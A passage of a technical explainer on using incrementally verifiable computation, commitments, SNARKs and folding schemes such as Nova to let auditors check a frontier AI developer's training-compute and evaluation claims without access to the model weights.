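# Can incrementally verifiable computation let auditors check a frontier model's training and evaluation claims without seeing its weights?

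## What an auditor wants to check, and the tools for checking hidden data

Incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) is a cryptographic method for proving that someone carried out a long computation correctly. At each step, whoever runs the computation produces a short proof that covers that step and every earlier one, so an outsider only has to check the last proof. Training a large AI model is a very long computation, and the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models keep those models secret. IVC might let such a company prove how it trained a model, or how the model scored on a test, without showing anyone the model.

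The developer of a model makes claims about it, and an auditor, who might be a regulator, a government institute, a customer or a foreign state, wants to check those claims from outside. The developer mainly withholds the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, sell it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the safety organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, attributes the secrecy to commercial and national security reasons. It also reports that in early 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because the model might help attackers break into computer systems. A developer with that worry will hesitate to send the weights to an outside auditor.

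### Where outsiders rely on the developer's figures

Rules on frontier AI now depend on numbers that only the developer can produce. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer has heavier duties. The developer counts the operations itself and, under Article 52, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and supply the information that demonstrates this.

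The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give two ways to count operations. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The other, for a common type of language model, is C ≈ 6·P·D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Developers may use any method, provided that in their own "best judgement" the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ may therefore in good faith have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The count also includes computing that leaves no visible trace in the finished model. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains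 on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts, even though outsiders never see the 90 it discarded.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers publish their own transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verifying the evidence is harder than disclosing it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre,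 Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that enforcement of compute thresholds relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to check a training run.

European regulators do have more to go on than the developer's word. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the Commission can also ask for the weights themselves, the source code and access to the machines that host the model when it carries out an evaluation.

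But only one regulator has that power, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff as of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An insurer or a foreign government has no such right. An evaluator who has the weights can rerun a safety test, but still cannot reliably tell from them which documents the developer trained on or how many operations the training used.

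### Training claims and evaluation claims

It therefore helps to distinguish training claims from evaluation claims. A training claim is about how the developer produced a model, such as "We used fewer than 10²⁵ operations" or "We trained on this fixed dataset, from which we had removed all papers on dangerous viruses." An evaluation claim is about how a finished model performs on given inputs, for example that it correctly answered 12% of a set of questions on chemical weapons, or that it refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests.

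Evaluation claims have their own weakness, because the developer may test one version of a model and serve another. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop gave particular attention to proving which version is running, so that a user can tell whether outsiders evaluated that version. Training and evaluation claims also differ enormously in size.

A language model is a large formula that takes in a string of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and a forward pass is one run of the formula from input to output. Testing a model or answering a user requires only forward passes.

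Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer update to the forward pass. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y = w·x. If w is 2, the input x is 3 and the right answer is 9, the forward pass gives 6 and the squared error is 9. The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in the weight. Here the gradient is 2·(6 − 9)·3 = −18, so raising w slightly lowers the error. The optimizer update then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, w goes from 2 to 2.18, and the prediction goes from 6 to 6.54. A real run repeats these steps many times, updating hundreds of billions of weights at once on a fresh batch of text each time.

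Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so the next update depends on more than the current weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of a run. Its weights are enough to run the model, but replaying the training from that point also requires the optimizer's averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, among other things that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list. For a model with 405 billion weights, the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes.

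The factor 6 in the Commission's formula comes from these passes. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 chips. Running the same model over a test of a million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The training run is about 47 million times larger than the test, and a proof system has to handle computations of both sizes to cover both kinds of claim.

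### Fixing hidden data: commitments and Merkle trees

Before anyone can prove something about hidden data, the developer has to fix what the data are by publishing a commitment. To make one, the developer runs the data and a random string through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the developer cannot later swap in other data without detection. Without the random string, an auditor who suspected that the data included a certain public document could hash a guess at the data and compare the result with the published hash.

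One hash of a whole dataset has a drawback: to show that a single document belongs to it, the developer would have to reveal everything. A Merkle tree gets round this by hashing in pairs. With four documents d1 to d4, and H for the hash function, it looks like this:

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
      h12 = H(h1, h2)          h34 = H(h3, h4)
  h1 = H(d1)   h2 = H(d2)   h3 = H(d3)   h4 = H(d4)
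```

The developer publishes only the root. To show that d3 is the third document, it gives the auditor d3, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes d3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. Documents d1, d2 and d4 stay hidden, provided the developer mixes a random string into each leaf. The saving grows with the size of the tree. For 2³⁰ documents (about a billion), the path to any one of them takes 30 hashes. The tree can hold weights as well as documents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before training starts, the developer publish a single hash covering a description of the model's architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights.

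A commitment only fixes the data, so a developer could commit to random noise and describe it as a carefully filtered dataset. Opening a leaf would expose the fraud, but it would also reveal the data in that leaf, and the weights are supposed to stay hidden.

### Turning a computation into equations

To prove something about data that stay hidden, the developer first rewrites the computation as a list of equations, or constraints. Suppose a tiny model computes y = (w·x + b)². With names for the intermediate results, this becomes:

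```
a = w · x
s = a + b
y = s · s
```

The auditor knows the input x and the output y. Only the developer knows the other values, w, b, a and s, which cryptographers call the witness. If all three equations hold, the model with weights w and b gives y on input x.

More equations encode the hash function itself and require that w and b, together with their random string, hash to the published commitment. Without these equations, which are easy to overlook, a developer could invent any w and b that gave a favorable y. SHA-256 takes a great many equations to encode, so designers of proof systems often prefer hash functions designed for such proofs, such as Poseidon.

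The numbers in the equations belong to a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. If p is 97, x is 3, w is 5 and b is 4, then a is 15, s is 19, and y is 361, which wraps around to 70. Practical systems use primes between about 31 and 256 bits long. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, and the proofs depend on simple rules that polynomials over the field follow.

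AI chips instead use floating-point numbers and round after nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Most proof systems therefore substitute fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers: at a scale of 256, the number 1.25 becomes 320. The proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for claims about a model's output, but not for claims about the exact sequence of operations in a training run.

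### SNARKs

Writing a real model's computation as equations produces billions of them, too many for an auditor to check one by one even if the developer showed the witness. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that the developer knows a witness that satisfies all of them.

Such a proof system needs completeness, soundness, zero knowledge and succinctness. Completeness means that a developer with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the auditor will accept. Soundness means that a developer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a procedure that lacks the witness but has some advantage that real provers do not, such as choosing the auditor's random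 questions in advance. If the simulator's proofs look just like genuine ones, then genuine ones cannot carry information about the witness. A SNARK with this property is called a zkSNARK. Succinctness means that the proof is far smaller than the computation and that checking it is far quicker than redoing the computation. Some SNARKs are only a few hundred bytes long, and some of these depend on a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters once from a secret that must then be destroyed.

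The word "knowledge" in the name matters because a proof that matching weights merely exist would be worthless. Every hash value has a vast number of possible inputs, so for almost any commitment and any test score, some weights probably match both. The SNARK has to show that the developer actually has such weights, and no one has enough computing power to find a second set that hashes to the same commitment.

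A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness (the private inputs, such as the weights) but not the statement being proved. For example, an auditor who checks a claim that a model scored 83% learns the score. In many designs the auditor also sees the system of equations, and its structure reveals the model's architecture, which developers guard nearly as closely as the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention this leak among the standing objections to proofs of training, and their design keeps the architecture in a private specification that the developer commits to beforehand.

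### Random challenges and the Fiat–Shamir transform

Proof systems can cover a billion equations with a short check by combining them into a claim that two polynomials are equal, then testing that claim at a random point. The test works because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. For example, over the field with 97 elements, t² and 3t − 2 agree only at t = 1 and t = 2, so a randomly chosen t tells them apart with probability 95/97. If the degree is about a billion and the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, a false claim passes with probability about 2⁻⁹⁸.

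The developer must commit to its polynomials before the auditor draws a random point, called the challenge. The developer then answers the challenge. If the developer knew the point in advance, it could choose false polynomials that agree at that point.

In a live exchange, the auditor has to be present for every proof, and a third party who reads the record later cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on the challenges beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the auditor from the exchange by having the developer compute each challenge as a hash of the statement and everything it has committed to so far. The developer cannot steer the challenges, because changing any commitment produces a new and unpredictable one. The resulting proof is a file that any number of auditors can check, even years later.

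The transform lets a developer keep trying privately with the hash function until it gets a lucky challenge. A 2⁻⁹⁸ chance that a false claim passes is small enough when a live auditor issues a single challenge. But a developer that can make 2⁸⁰ attempts has about a 2⁻¹⁸ chance of success, or one in 260,000, so designers have to choose larger fields or repeat the test. The security argument also assumes, without proof, that the hash function's outputs behave as if they were truly random.

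### Sumcheck and lookups

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which is commonly proved with the sumcheck protocol. Every entry of a product C = A·B is a sum, C(i,j) = Σₖ A(i,k)·B(k,j). The auditor picks a random point on a polynomial that encodes all of C, which leaves one sum over k to check instead of one for every entry. In each round of sumcheck, the developer sends a small polynomial in one variable, and the auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Setting the variable to a random value then turns the claim into one about a sum half as long. For matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, twelve rounds leave one value to check for A and one for B, and the developer proves these against its commitments. Functions such as the exponential, which language models use when they weigh one token against another, cannot be written as short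 polynomials. Lookup arguments handle these functions with a table of every permitted input and its output, and the developer proves that each input-output pair in its computation appears in the table. Lookups can also check rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a system called zkLLM that combines sumcheck with a lookup method for the non-arithmetic operations and proves a forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

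### What has to hold

A forward pass is a single computation of modest length. A training run consists of a huge number of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. IVC handles such chains by making each new proof also show that the previous proof is valid. Five premises must hold for an auditor to use IVC to check a developer's claim without the weights, and a premise that holds for evaluation claims may fail for training claims.

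1. The parties can write the claim as a chain of steps that start from committed data.
2. The developer can afford to produce the proofs, in money and in time.
3. The arithmetic in the proof matches what the chips computed, or differs from it too little to affect the claim.
4. The setup, the cryptographic assumptions and the software behind the proof deserve the auditor's trust.
5. The statement that the developer proves is the one the auditor wanted to know about, and it concerns the model that people actually use.

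## Incrementally verifiable computation: one proof for a chain of steps

Valiant (2008), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, introduced IVC by imagining a computation so long that many generations of people have to run it. Each generation must leave the next the current state of the computation and a proof that the state is correct, because successors who doubted it might abandon the project. A full record of the earlier work would serve as a proof, but it would grow until nobody had time to read it. Valiant asked whether the proof could stay short however long the computation had run, without greatly increasing the time and memory required.

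A training run is also a chain of steps, and the auditor arrives at the end without the time or permission to examine everything that came before.

### The definition

An IVC scheme applies to a step function F that someone runs again and again. Let z₀ be the starting state and z_t the state after t steps. At each step, F takes the current state and a secret input s_t:

```
z_t = F(z_{t-1}, s_t)
```

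With each new state, the prover produces a proof π_t that it knows a sequence of secret inputs s₁, …, s_t leading from z₀ to z_t in exactly t applications of F. To make π_t, the prover needs only the previous proof π_{t-1}, the states before and after the step, and s_t. To check it, the verifier needs F, t, z₀, z_t and π_t, but none of the states in between.

*Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2022) states the formal definition, which adapts the requirements for a SNARK. Completeness means that anyone who holds a valid proof for t − 1 steps and carries out the next step correctly can always produce a valid proof for t steps. The definition also requires knowledge soundness, a stronger form of soundness. If an efficient prover gets the verifier to accept, an efficient procedure called an extractor can recover from that prover a full sequence of secret inputs that leads from z₀ to z_t,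 except with negligible probability. Succinctness means that the proof's size does not grow with the number of steps. The definition does not require zero knowledge, so a developer with secret weights needs an additional tool to provide it.

The words "some sequence" matter to an auditor because, if F accepts any batch of text as its secret input, the proof shows only that the developer trained on some text. To tie the run to a committed dataset, F has to check a Merkle path from each batch to the published root. Likewise, the developer can break any other rule for the run without invalidating the proof unless F checks that rule.

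### One recursive step

The most direct way to build IVC uses a SNARK that proves statements about its own verifier. At each step the prover fills in a circuit, which is another name for a system of equations that encodes a computation. The circuit runs F, and it also runs the SNARK verifier on the previous proof:

```
Circuit at step t
  public:   t, z_0, z_t
  secret:   z_{t-1}, s_t, π_{t-1}
  check 1:  z_t = F(z_{t-1}, s_t)
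  check 2:  if t = 1:  z_{t-1} = z_0
            if t > 1:  the verifier accepts π_{t-1} for (t-1, z_0, z_{t-1})
```

The new proof π_t is a SNARK showing that both checks pass. An auditor who accepts it learns that step t was correct and that the prover had an acceptable proof for step t − 1. That earlier proof showed that step t − 1 was correct and that the prover had an acceptable proof for step t − 2, and so on back to step 1, where the circuit compares the state with z₀. The auditor sees only the last proof. Every step repeats z₀ as a public value, so a prover cannot switch to a different starting point partway through.

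The "knowledge" in a SNARK is essential here because the prover must actually have had each earlier proof. Many acceptable proofs of false statements exist, although they are very hard to find, so showing only that an acceptable π_{t-1} exists would mean nothing. Valiant contrasts being convinced that another person is convinced with being convinced only that the person could be, which is no evidence of anything.

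The verifier also has to be small. *Recursive Proof Composition from Accumulation Schemes* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the verifier's circuit grew in proportion to the claim it checked, the claims would grow exponentially. For example, if the verifier were twice as large as the claim, the claim would double at every step and be about a billion times larger after thirty steps. A verifier much smaller than the claim cannot read the whole circuit that the claim is about, so designers compute a short digest of the circuit once, before the run begins, and give the verifier the digest instead. A circuit cannot contain its own digest, so the prover supplies the digest as an input at every step, and the auditor confirms at the end that it was the right one.

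### A training run of three steps

Suppose a model has a single weight w and the best value for it is 4. The gradient is w − 4, and with a step size of 0.5 each update is w′ = w − 0.5(w − 4). Starting from 0, the weight goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Doubling both sides of the update removes the fraction and gives 2w′ = w + 4.

In the definition of IVC the first and last states are public, and a developer does not want to publish weights. The state therefore has to be a commitment to the weight, and the weight itself becomes part of the secret input. Write c_t = H(w_t, r_t) for the commitment after step t, where H is a hash function and r_t a random string. The step function then works as follows:

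```
F takes the commitment c_{t-1} and the secret values w_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, r_t
  1. check that H(w_{t-1}, r_{t-1}) = c_{t-1}
  2. find w_t from 2·w_t = w_{t-1} + 4
  3. output c_t = H(w_t, r_t)
```

| Proof | Secret weights in this step | What the proof asserts |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0 and 2 | One update turns the weight behind c₀ into the weight behind c₁. |
| π₂ | 2 and 3 | An update turns the weight behind c₁ into the weight behind c₂, and the verifier accepts π₁. So two updates lead from c₀ to c₂. |
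| π₃ | 3 and 3.5 | An update turns the weight behind c₂ into the weight behind c₃, and the verifier accepts π₂. So three updates lead from c₀ to c₃. |

The auditor receives the update rule, the step count 3, the commitments c₀ and c₃, and π₃. The weights and random strings stay secret, and the developer can delete π₁ and π₂ once it has used them.

Suppose the developer falsely claims that the final weight is 9. The last step fails, because 2·9 is 18 and 3 + 4 is 7. The developer could pretend that the previous weight was 14, which does lead to 9, but then the one before that must have been 24 and the starting weight 44, so faking the final weight requires faking the starting weight too. The auditor would still accept this proof if c₀ was a commitment to 44, so it needs an independent reason to believe that c₀ commits to the right starting weight. The developer could reveal that weight, or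 F could derive it from a public random seed.

### From chains to graphs

IVC assumes one prover and one sequence of steps. Chiesa and Tromer (2010) removed both restrictions in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*. In their main example, Alice runs a large computation, y = F(x), and publishes y with a proof. Bob later computes z = G(y). He can then prove that z = G(F(x)) using his own work and Alice's proof, without running F again.

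Proof-carrying data (PCD) extends IVC to any number of parties who pass messages along a graph without loops. Each message carries a proof that it and its whole history comply with an agreed rule, which can be any property that each party could check locally. IVC is the case in which the graph is a single path. PCD would suit AI development, where one company often trains a model and another adapts it. The second company could give an auditor one proof covering both stages, without either company showing the other all of its data. The proofs passed between the companies would then have to be zero-knowledge, which Chiesa and Tromer's were not.

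Chiesa and Tromer also needed every party to have a trusted hardware token that signed its inputs together with fresh random numbers. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2012) removed this requirement in *Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data*. They showed that any SNARK whose proofs anyone can check, combined with a collision-resistant hash function, yields PCD for long paths and for graphs of small depth. They used this result to build SNARKs whose prover needs the time and memory of the original computation multiplied by a factor that depends on the security level but not on the computation's length. In practice, that factor can be enormous.

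In *Scalable Zero Knowledge via Cycles of Elliptic Curves*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2016) measured the speed and memory use of the first working recursive system. A SNARK verifier does its arithmetic in a different finite field from the one the SNARK's own equations use, and simulating one field inside another is very slow. To avoid this, they alternated between two elliptic curves (the algebraic structures behind many SNARKs), chosen so that each curve's arithmetic fits the other's equations. Each step proved a single instruction on a simple 32-bit processor and took 26.2 seconds and about a gigabyte of memory. An earlier system that proved the whole program at once took 0.05 seconds and 3.1 megabytes of memory per instruction. At these rates, a program of a million instructions would take the recursive system 303 days and about a gigabyte of memory, while proving it all at once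 would take 14 hours and 3.1 terabytes.

### Accumulation

In that prototype, the prover used less memory but ran hundreds of times slower, because every step had to prove a complete run of the SNARK verifier. *Halo* (Bowe, Grigg and Hopwood, 2019) postpones the slow part of verification. In the proof system it uses, checking a proof takes some quick work and one slow calculation, f. The circuit at each step does the quick work and accepts the prover's result for f without checking it. The first step leaves an unchecked claim, v₁ = f(x₁), and the next leaves another, v₂ = f(x₂). A short exchange with a random challenge combines these into a single claim, v₃ = f(x₃), which will almost certainly be false if either of the others was. The next step merges this claim with its own new one, and so on, so that only one unchecked claim remains at the end. The auditor checks it by calculating f once.

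The method of Bowe and colleagues removed the trusted setup that earlier recursive systems required, and its proofs stayed the same size however many were nested. They made no formal claim that it was secure. Bünz and colleagues supplied the theory, which they called an accumulation scheme. An accumulation prover merges each new proof into a running object called the accumulator. An accumulation verifier checks the merge and is small enough to go inside the step circuit. A decider then does the slow check on the final accumulator, and if it accepts, every proof that went into the accumulator was valid. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2021) later showed that the same approach works even when the proofs at each step are long, since nobody has to check them in full along the way.

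### Folding

Kothapalli and colleagues took postponement furthest. In their system, Nova, the prover makes no SNARK during the run and instead merges the unproved claims.

For example, suppose a claim consists of one equation, a·b = c, with all three values secret. A developer has two such claims, 2·3 = 6 and 4·5 = 20, and wants to replace them with one. Picking a random number r and adding r times the second claim's values to the first's does not produce a valid claim. With r = 10, a = 2 + 40 = 42, b = 3 + 50 = 53 and c = 6 + 200 = 206, but 42·53 = 2,226. Multiplying the two sums produces the cross terms 2·50 and 40·3, which have no counterpart in c. It also multiplies the second claim's product by r², where c has only r.

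Nova solves this by allowing a looser kind of equation with two extra numbers, a scaling factor u and an error term e:

```
a·b = u·c + e          (an ordinary claim has u = 1 and e = 0)
```

To fold claim 1 and claim 2 with a random challenge r, the prover calculates:

```
a = a1 + r·a2      b = b1 + r·b2      c = c1 + r·c2      u = u1 + r·u2

T = a1·b2 + a2·b1 - u1·c2 - u2·c1
e = e1 + r·T + r²·e2
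```

In the example, u is 11 and T is 2·5 + 4·3 − 20 − 6 = −4, so e is −40. The folded claim is 42·53 = 11·206 − 40, and both sides equal 2,226. Expanding (a1 + r·a2)·(b1 + r·b2) shows that the folded claim is true whenever the two original claims are. It has the same form as the original claims, so the developer can fold it with a third claim, then a fourth, for as long as the run lasts.

If the second claim had been the false 4·5 = 21, then c would be 216 and the folded equation would need an error term of −150, but the formula for T gives −5, which makes the error term −50. A cheating prover that knew r would be 10 could get −150 by declaring T to be −15, but it has to commit to T before it learns r. Whatever T it commits to, at most two values of r make the false claim pass, out of about 2²⁵⁵ in the fields that Nova uses.

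A real step involves millions or billions of equations, so a, b, c, e and T become long lists of numbers. Nova's commitments, unlike SHA-256 hashes, let anyone add the commitment to one list to r times the commitment to another and get the commitment to the combined list. The verifier therefore combines a few short strings instead of the lists themselves, and its work does not depend on how many equations a step contains. The largest part of that work is two multiplications on an elliptic curve.

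Nova's step circuit runs F and this small folding verifier instead of the SNARK verifier. The folding verifier merges the claim about the previous step into a running claim about all the steps before it. At the end, the prover has two claims, one about the last step and one about all the earlier steps. It folds them into one claim and proves it with a single zkSNARK, which the auditor checks.

The zkSNARK keeps the prover's secret values hidden as well as making the proof smaller. To prove a folded claim, the prover needs weighted sums of the secret values from every step. Before the zkSNARK is applied, Nova's IVC proof contains these sums in the open, so a developer must not share it. *LatticeBlindFold* (Dall'Ava, 2026) reports that in almost every folding scheme since Nova, the messages exchanged during folding also leak information about the secrets. A developer that does all the folding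 on its own machines can keep most of those messages private, but it still needs a scheme whose published proof reveals nothing about the secrets. *HyperNova* achieves this by randomizing the IVC proof with one more fold, without a separate zkSNARK.

Nova also requires every step to use the same equations. Ordinary training fits this well because it repeats the same update, and anything that varies, such as the step size, can be an input. A run that switched between different kinds of step would need a Nova circuit large enough for all of them. With HyperNova, the proving work for each step depends only on the kind of step performed.

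### What the prover and the auditor pay

Let N be the number of steps, C_F the cost of proving one run of F, and C_V the cost of proving whatever the circuit does about the previous step. C_V is the recursion overhead. Then:

```
total proving cost    ≈  N · (C_F + C_V), plus one final proof
prover's memory       ≈  what one step needs
auditor's work           does not grow with N
```

Most of the progress since 2014 has gone into reducing C_V. Kothapalli and colleagues measured it for Nova at about 10,000 constraints and reported how many times larger it was in other systems, which gives the following estimates:

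| Approach | What the circuit does about the previous step | Recursion overhead (constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| SNARK without a trusted setup | verifies its proof in full | over 1,000,000 |
| Halo | verifies part of its proof and postpones the rest | over 130,000 |
| SNARK with a trusted setup | verifies its proof in full | over 100,000 |
| *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* | postpones most of the check of a long proof | over 40,000, later about half that |
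| Nova | folds its claim, with no proof | about 10,000 |

This overhead matters less when F is larger. In the toy run, F is one addition and two hashes, so nearly all the work would go into recursion. For a step of about a million constraints, Nova adds only 1%. On a server with 16 processor cores, Kothapalli and colleagues folded such a step in about one second and produced the final zkSNARK in about 25 seconds. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 steps would take under 20 minutes and a chain of a million steps about 12 days. In both cases the auditor would receive a proof of 8 or 9 kilobytes.

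An update of a frontier model takes far more than a million constraints. If Meta had divided the training of Llama 3.1 405B into a million steps, each step would still have contained 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, so an overhead of 10,000 constraints is negligible by comparison. But IVC does not reduce the other term, N·C_F. The developer still has to prove every update, and recursion cannot make proving F take less computation than the underlying proof system requires. With IVC, the auditor no longer has to follow the run, and the prover no longer has to hold the whole run in memory at once.

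Even the memory for one step can be a problem. For a step of a million constraints, Nova's running proof is a little over 60 megabytes, or about 60 bytes per constraint. At that rate, a step of a trillion constraints would need about 60 terabytes. The developer can divide the work into smaller steps, such as one layer of the network at a time, but this adds recursion overhead, and the state must then include the half-finished calculation.

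The auditor's work can grow with the size of each step, but not with the number of steps. With the simplest commitments that Nova supports, checking the final proof takes time proportional to the number of constraints in F, even though the proof is tiny. This is manageable with a million constraints but becomes awkward with a trillion. Kothapalli and colleagues describe another kind of commitment, for which the checking time grows only with the logarithm of the step size, but it relies on a different cryptographic assumption.

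Newer folding schemes leave little room to reduce recursion overhead further. In *NeutronNova* (2026), the overhead is constant, the prover can fold many claims at once, and most of the prover's work is committing to the secret values. The overhead of schemes meant to withstand quantum computers is disputed. *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) lists low recursion overhead among its scheme's advantages. *ProtogaLattice* (Balbás, Nitulescu and Plançon, 2026) counters that all schemes of this family, including that one, have very large verifier circuits because they rely on sumcheck and call a hash function many times. The dispute matters a lot for a blockchain with small steps, but for a training update, C_F would probably be much larger than C_V whoever is right.

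### Other ways to cover many steps

A developer could instead write all N steps as one circuit and make a single SNARK for it. The auditor would still get one short proof, and the prover would avoid the overhead of recursion. But the prover would have to keep the intermediate values of the whole run in memory at once, which Ben-Sasson and colleagues put at 3.1 megabytes per processor instruction. In many such systems the parties must also fix the computation's maximum length beforehand, and the public parameters grow with that length. The prover can't produce a proof until the run is over, whereas an IVC prover can give an auditor a valid proof after any step. A single SNARK is usually the better choice for a computation that fits in memory, such as running a modest model on one question.

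A developer could instead prove each step separately. The auditor would check that every proof is valid and that the commitment at the end of each step matches the one at the start of the next. This avoids C_V entirely and lets different machines work on different steps, but the auditor has to download and check N proofs. That is a small job for a thousand steps, and even a million proofs of 9 kilobytes each, or 9 gigabytes in total, would be manageable for a government institute without much trouble. IVC has a clearer advantage when many outsiders want to check the same claim, or when a later proof has to build on the result.

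A hash chain takes almost no compute. At each step the developer hashes the previous hash together with the new weights, h_t = H(h_{t-1}, w_t), and publishes the final hash. After that, the developer cannot change any set of weights or their order without being inconsistent with the published hash. But the chain doesn't show how one set of weights led to the next. In the toy example, a developer could build a valid hash chain from 0, 2, 3 and 9. To find the fraud, an auditor would have to see the weights and redo the last update.

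### Chains and trees

In a simple chain, the prover cannot finish the proof for one step until it has the proof for the step before. A tree relaxes this. The prover makes a separate proof for each step, merges neighboring proofs in pairs, and goes on merging until one is left:

```
chain:   π1  →  π1–2  →  π1–3  →  π1–4

tree:               π1–4
              π1–2        π3–4
            π1    π2    π3    π4
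```

To merge the proofs for steps 1–2 and 3–4, the prover shows that it has a valid proof for each and that the state at the end of step 2 is the state at the start of step 3. Valiant's original construction merged proofs in a tree this way. The prover works from left to right and merges whenever it can, so after seven steps it holds one proof for steps 1–4, one for steps 5–6 and one for step 7. Even after a million steps, it holds about 20 proofs.

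A tree lets many machines work on the proof at once. Suppose that running a step takes one second and proving it takes 1,000 seconds. A run of a million steps lasts 12 days. Proving the steps one after another takes 32 years, and extra machines help only if they can share the work inside a single step. With a tree, 1,000 provers can keep pace with the run by each taking new steps as they become available, and 20 rounds of merging complete the proof. A tree requires slightly more total work, because it contains 2N − 2 verifications of earlier proofs, compared with N − 1 in a chain of N steps, but the difference is negligible when F is large. *HyperNova* and *NeutronNova* can also merge more than two claims at once, and merging 1,000 at a time covers a million steps in two levels. Shallow trees also have stronger security proofs than million-step chains, although there is no known attack on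 long chains.

*Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) argues that IVC is a poor fit for computations that normally run in parallel, because it verifies them step by step. Neural networks are an example, since thousands of chips do much of the work within a single update at the same time. A graph represents this parallel work better than a chain does. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) represents a network as a graph of matrix operations, reduces the claim about the whole network to claims about its parts, and compresses the result into one proof with a recursive SNARK. For M operations on matrices with n rows and columns, the prover's time grows with M·n², while the proof's size grows only with the logarithm of M·n. The proof also hides the graph, and therefore the model's architecture.

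The questions in a test do not depend on one another, so a developer can prove a model's answers in any order and combine the proofs in a tree afterwards. Training updates have to run in sequence, but the developer can still prove them in any order if it has the weights from the start of each update. For a model with 810 gigabytes of weights, saving them for a million updates would take 810 petabytes, before counting the optimizer's averages. Saving only every thousandth state would reduce this to 810 terabytes, and the developer could rerun the updates in between when it needed to prove them. The rerun would have to reproduce the original weights exactly, or the recomputed states would not match the next saved one.

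## A training run as a chain of proved steps

The three-step run with a single weight left out most of what a real training update depends on, including a dataset, the optimizer's running averages, and randomness. To turn real training into an IVC chain, a designer has to choose what state to carry from one update to the next and what to prove about each update. As Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, existing protocols prove the whole iterative process, starting from the training data and a random seed.

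### What the state carries

A state that is detailed enough for most training claims looks like this:

```
t      number of updates so far
C_W    commitment to the weights
C_M    commitment to the optimizer's running averages
R      Merkle root of the dataset
p      position in the data order
s      random seed
k      operations counted so far
```

The list takes up a few hundred bytes however large the model is, but the secret inputs behind the commitments can be very large. For a model with 405 billion weights and an optimizer that keeps two four-byte averages per weight, the averages alone take up 3.2 terabytes.

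It is tempting to leave out the averages, since an auditor cares about the weights. But a developer that could invent them could move the weights almost anywhere. Suppose the toy run had used momentum, a simple optimizer that keeps one average m of past gradients g:

```
m_t = 0.9·m_{t-1} + 0.1·g_t
w_t = w_{t-1} − 0.5·m_t
```

The weight is 3, its gradient is −1, and the developer wants to claim that the next weight is 9. This requires the average m_t to be −12, so the developer claims that the previous average was about −13.2, which satisfies every equation. The fraud fails only if C_M requires the previous average to equal the one that the last step produced and the starting state has an average of zero.

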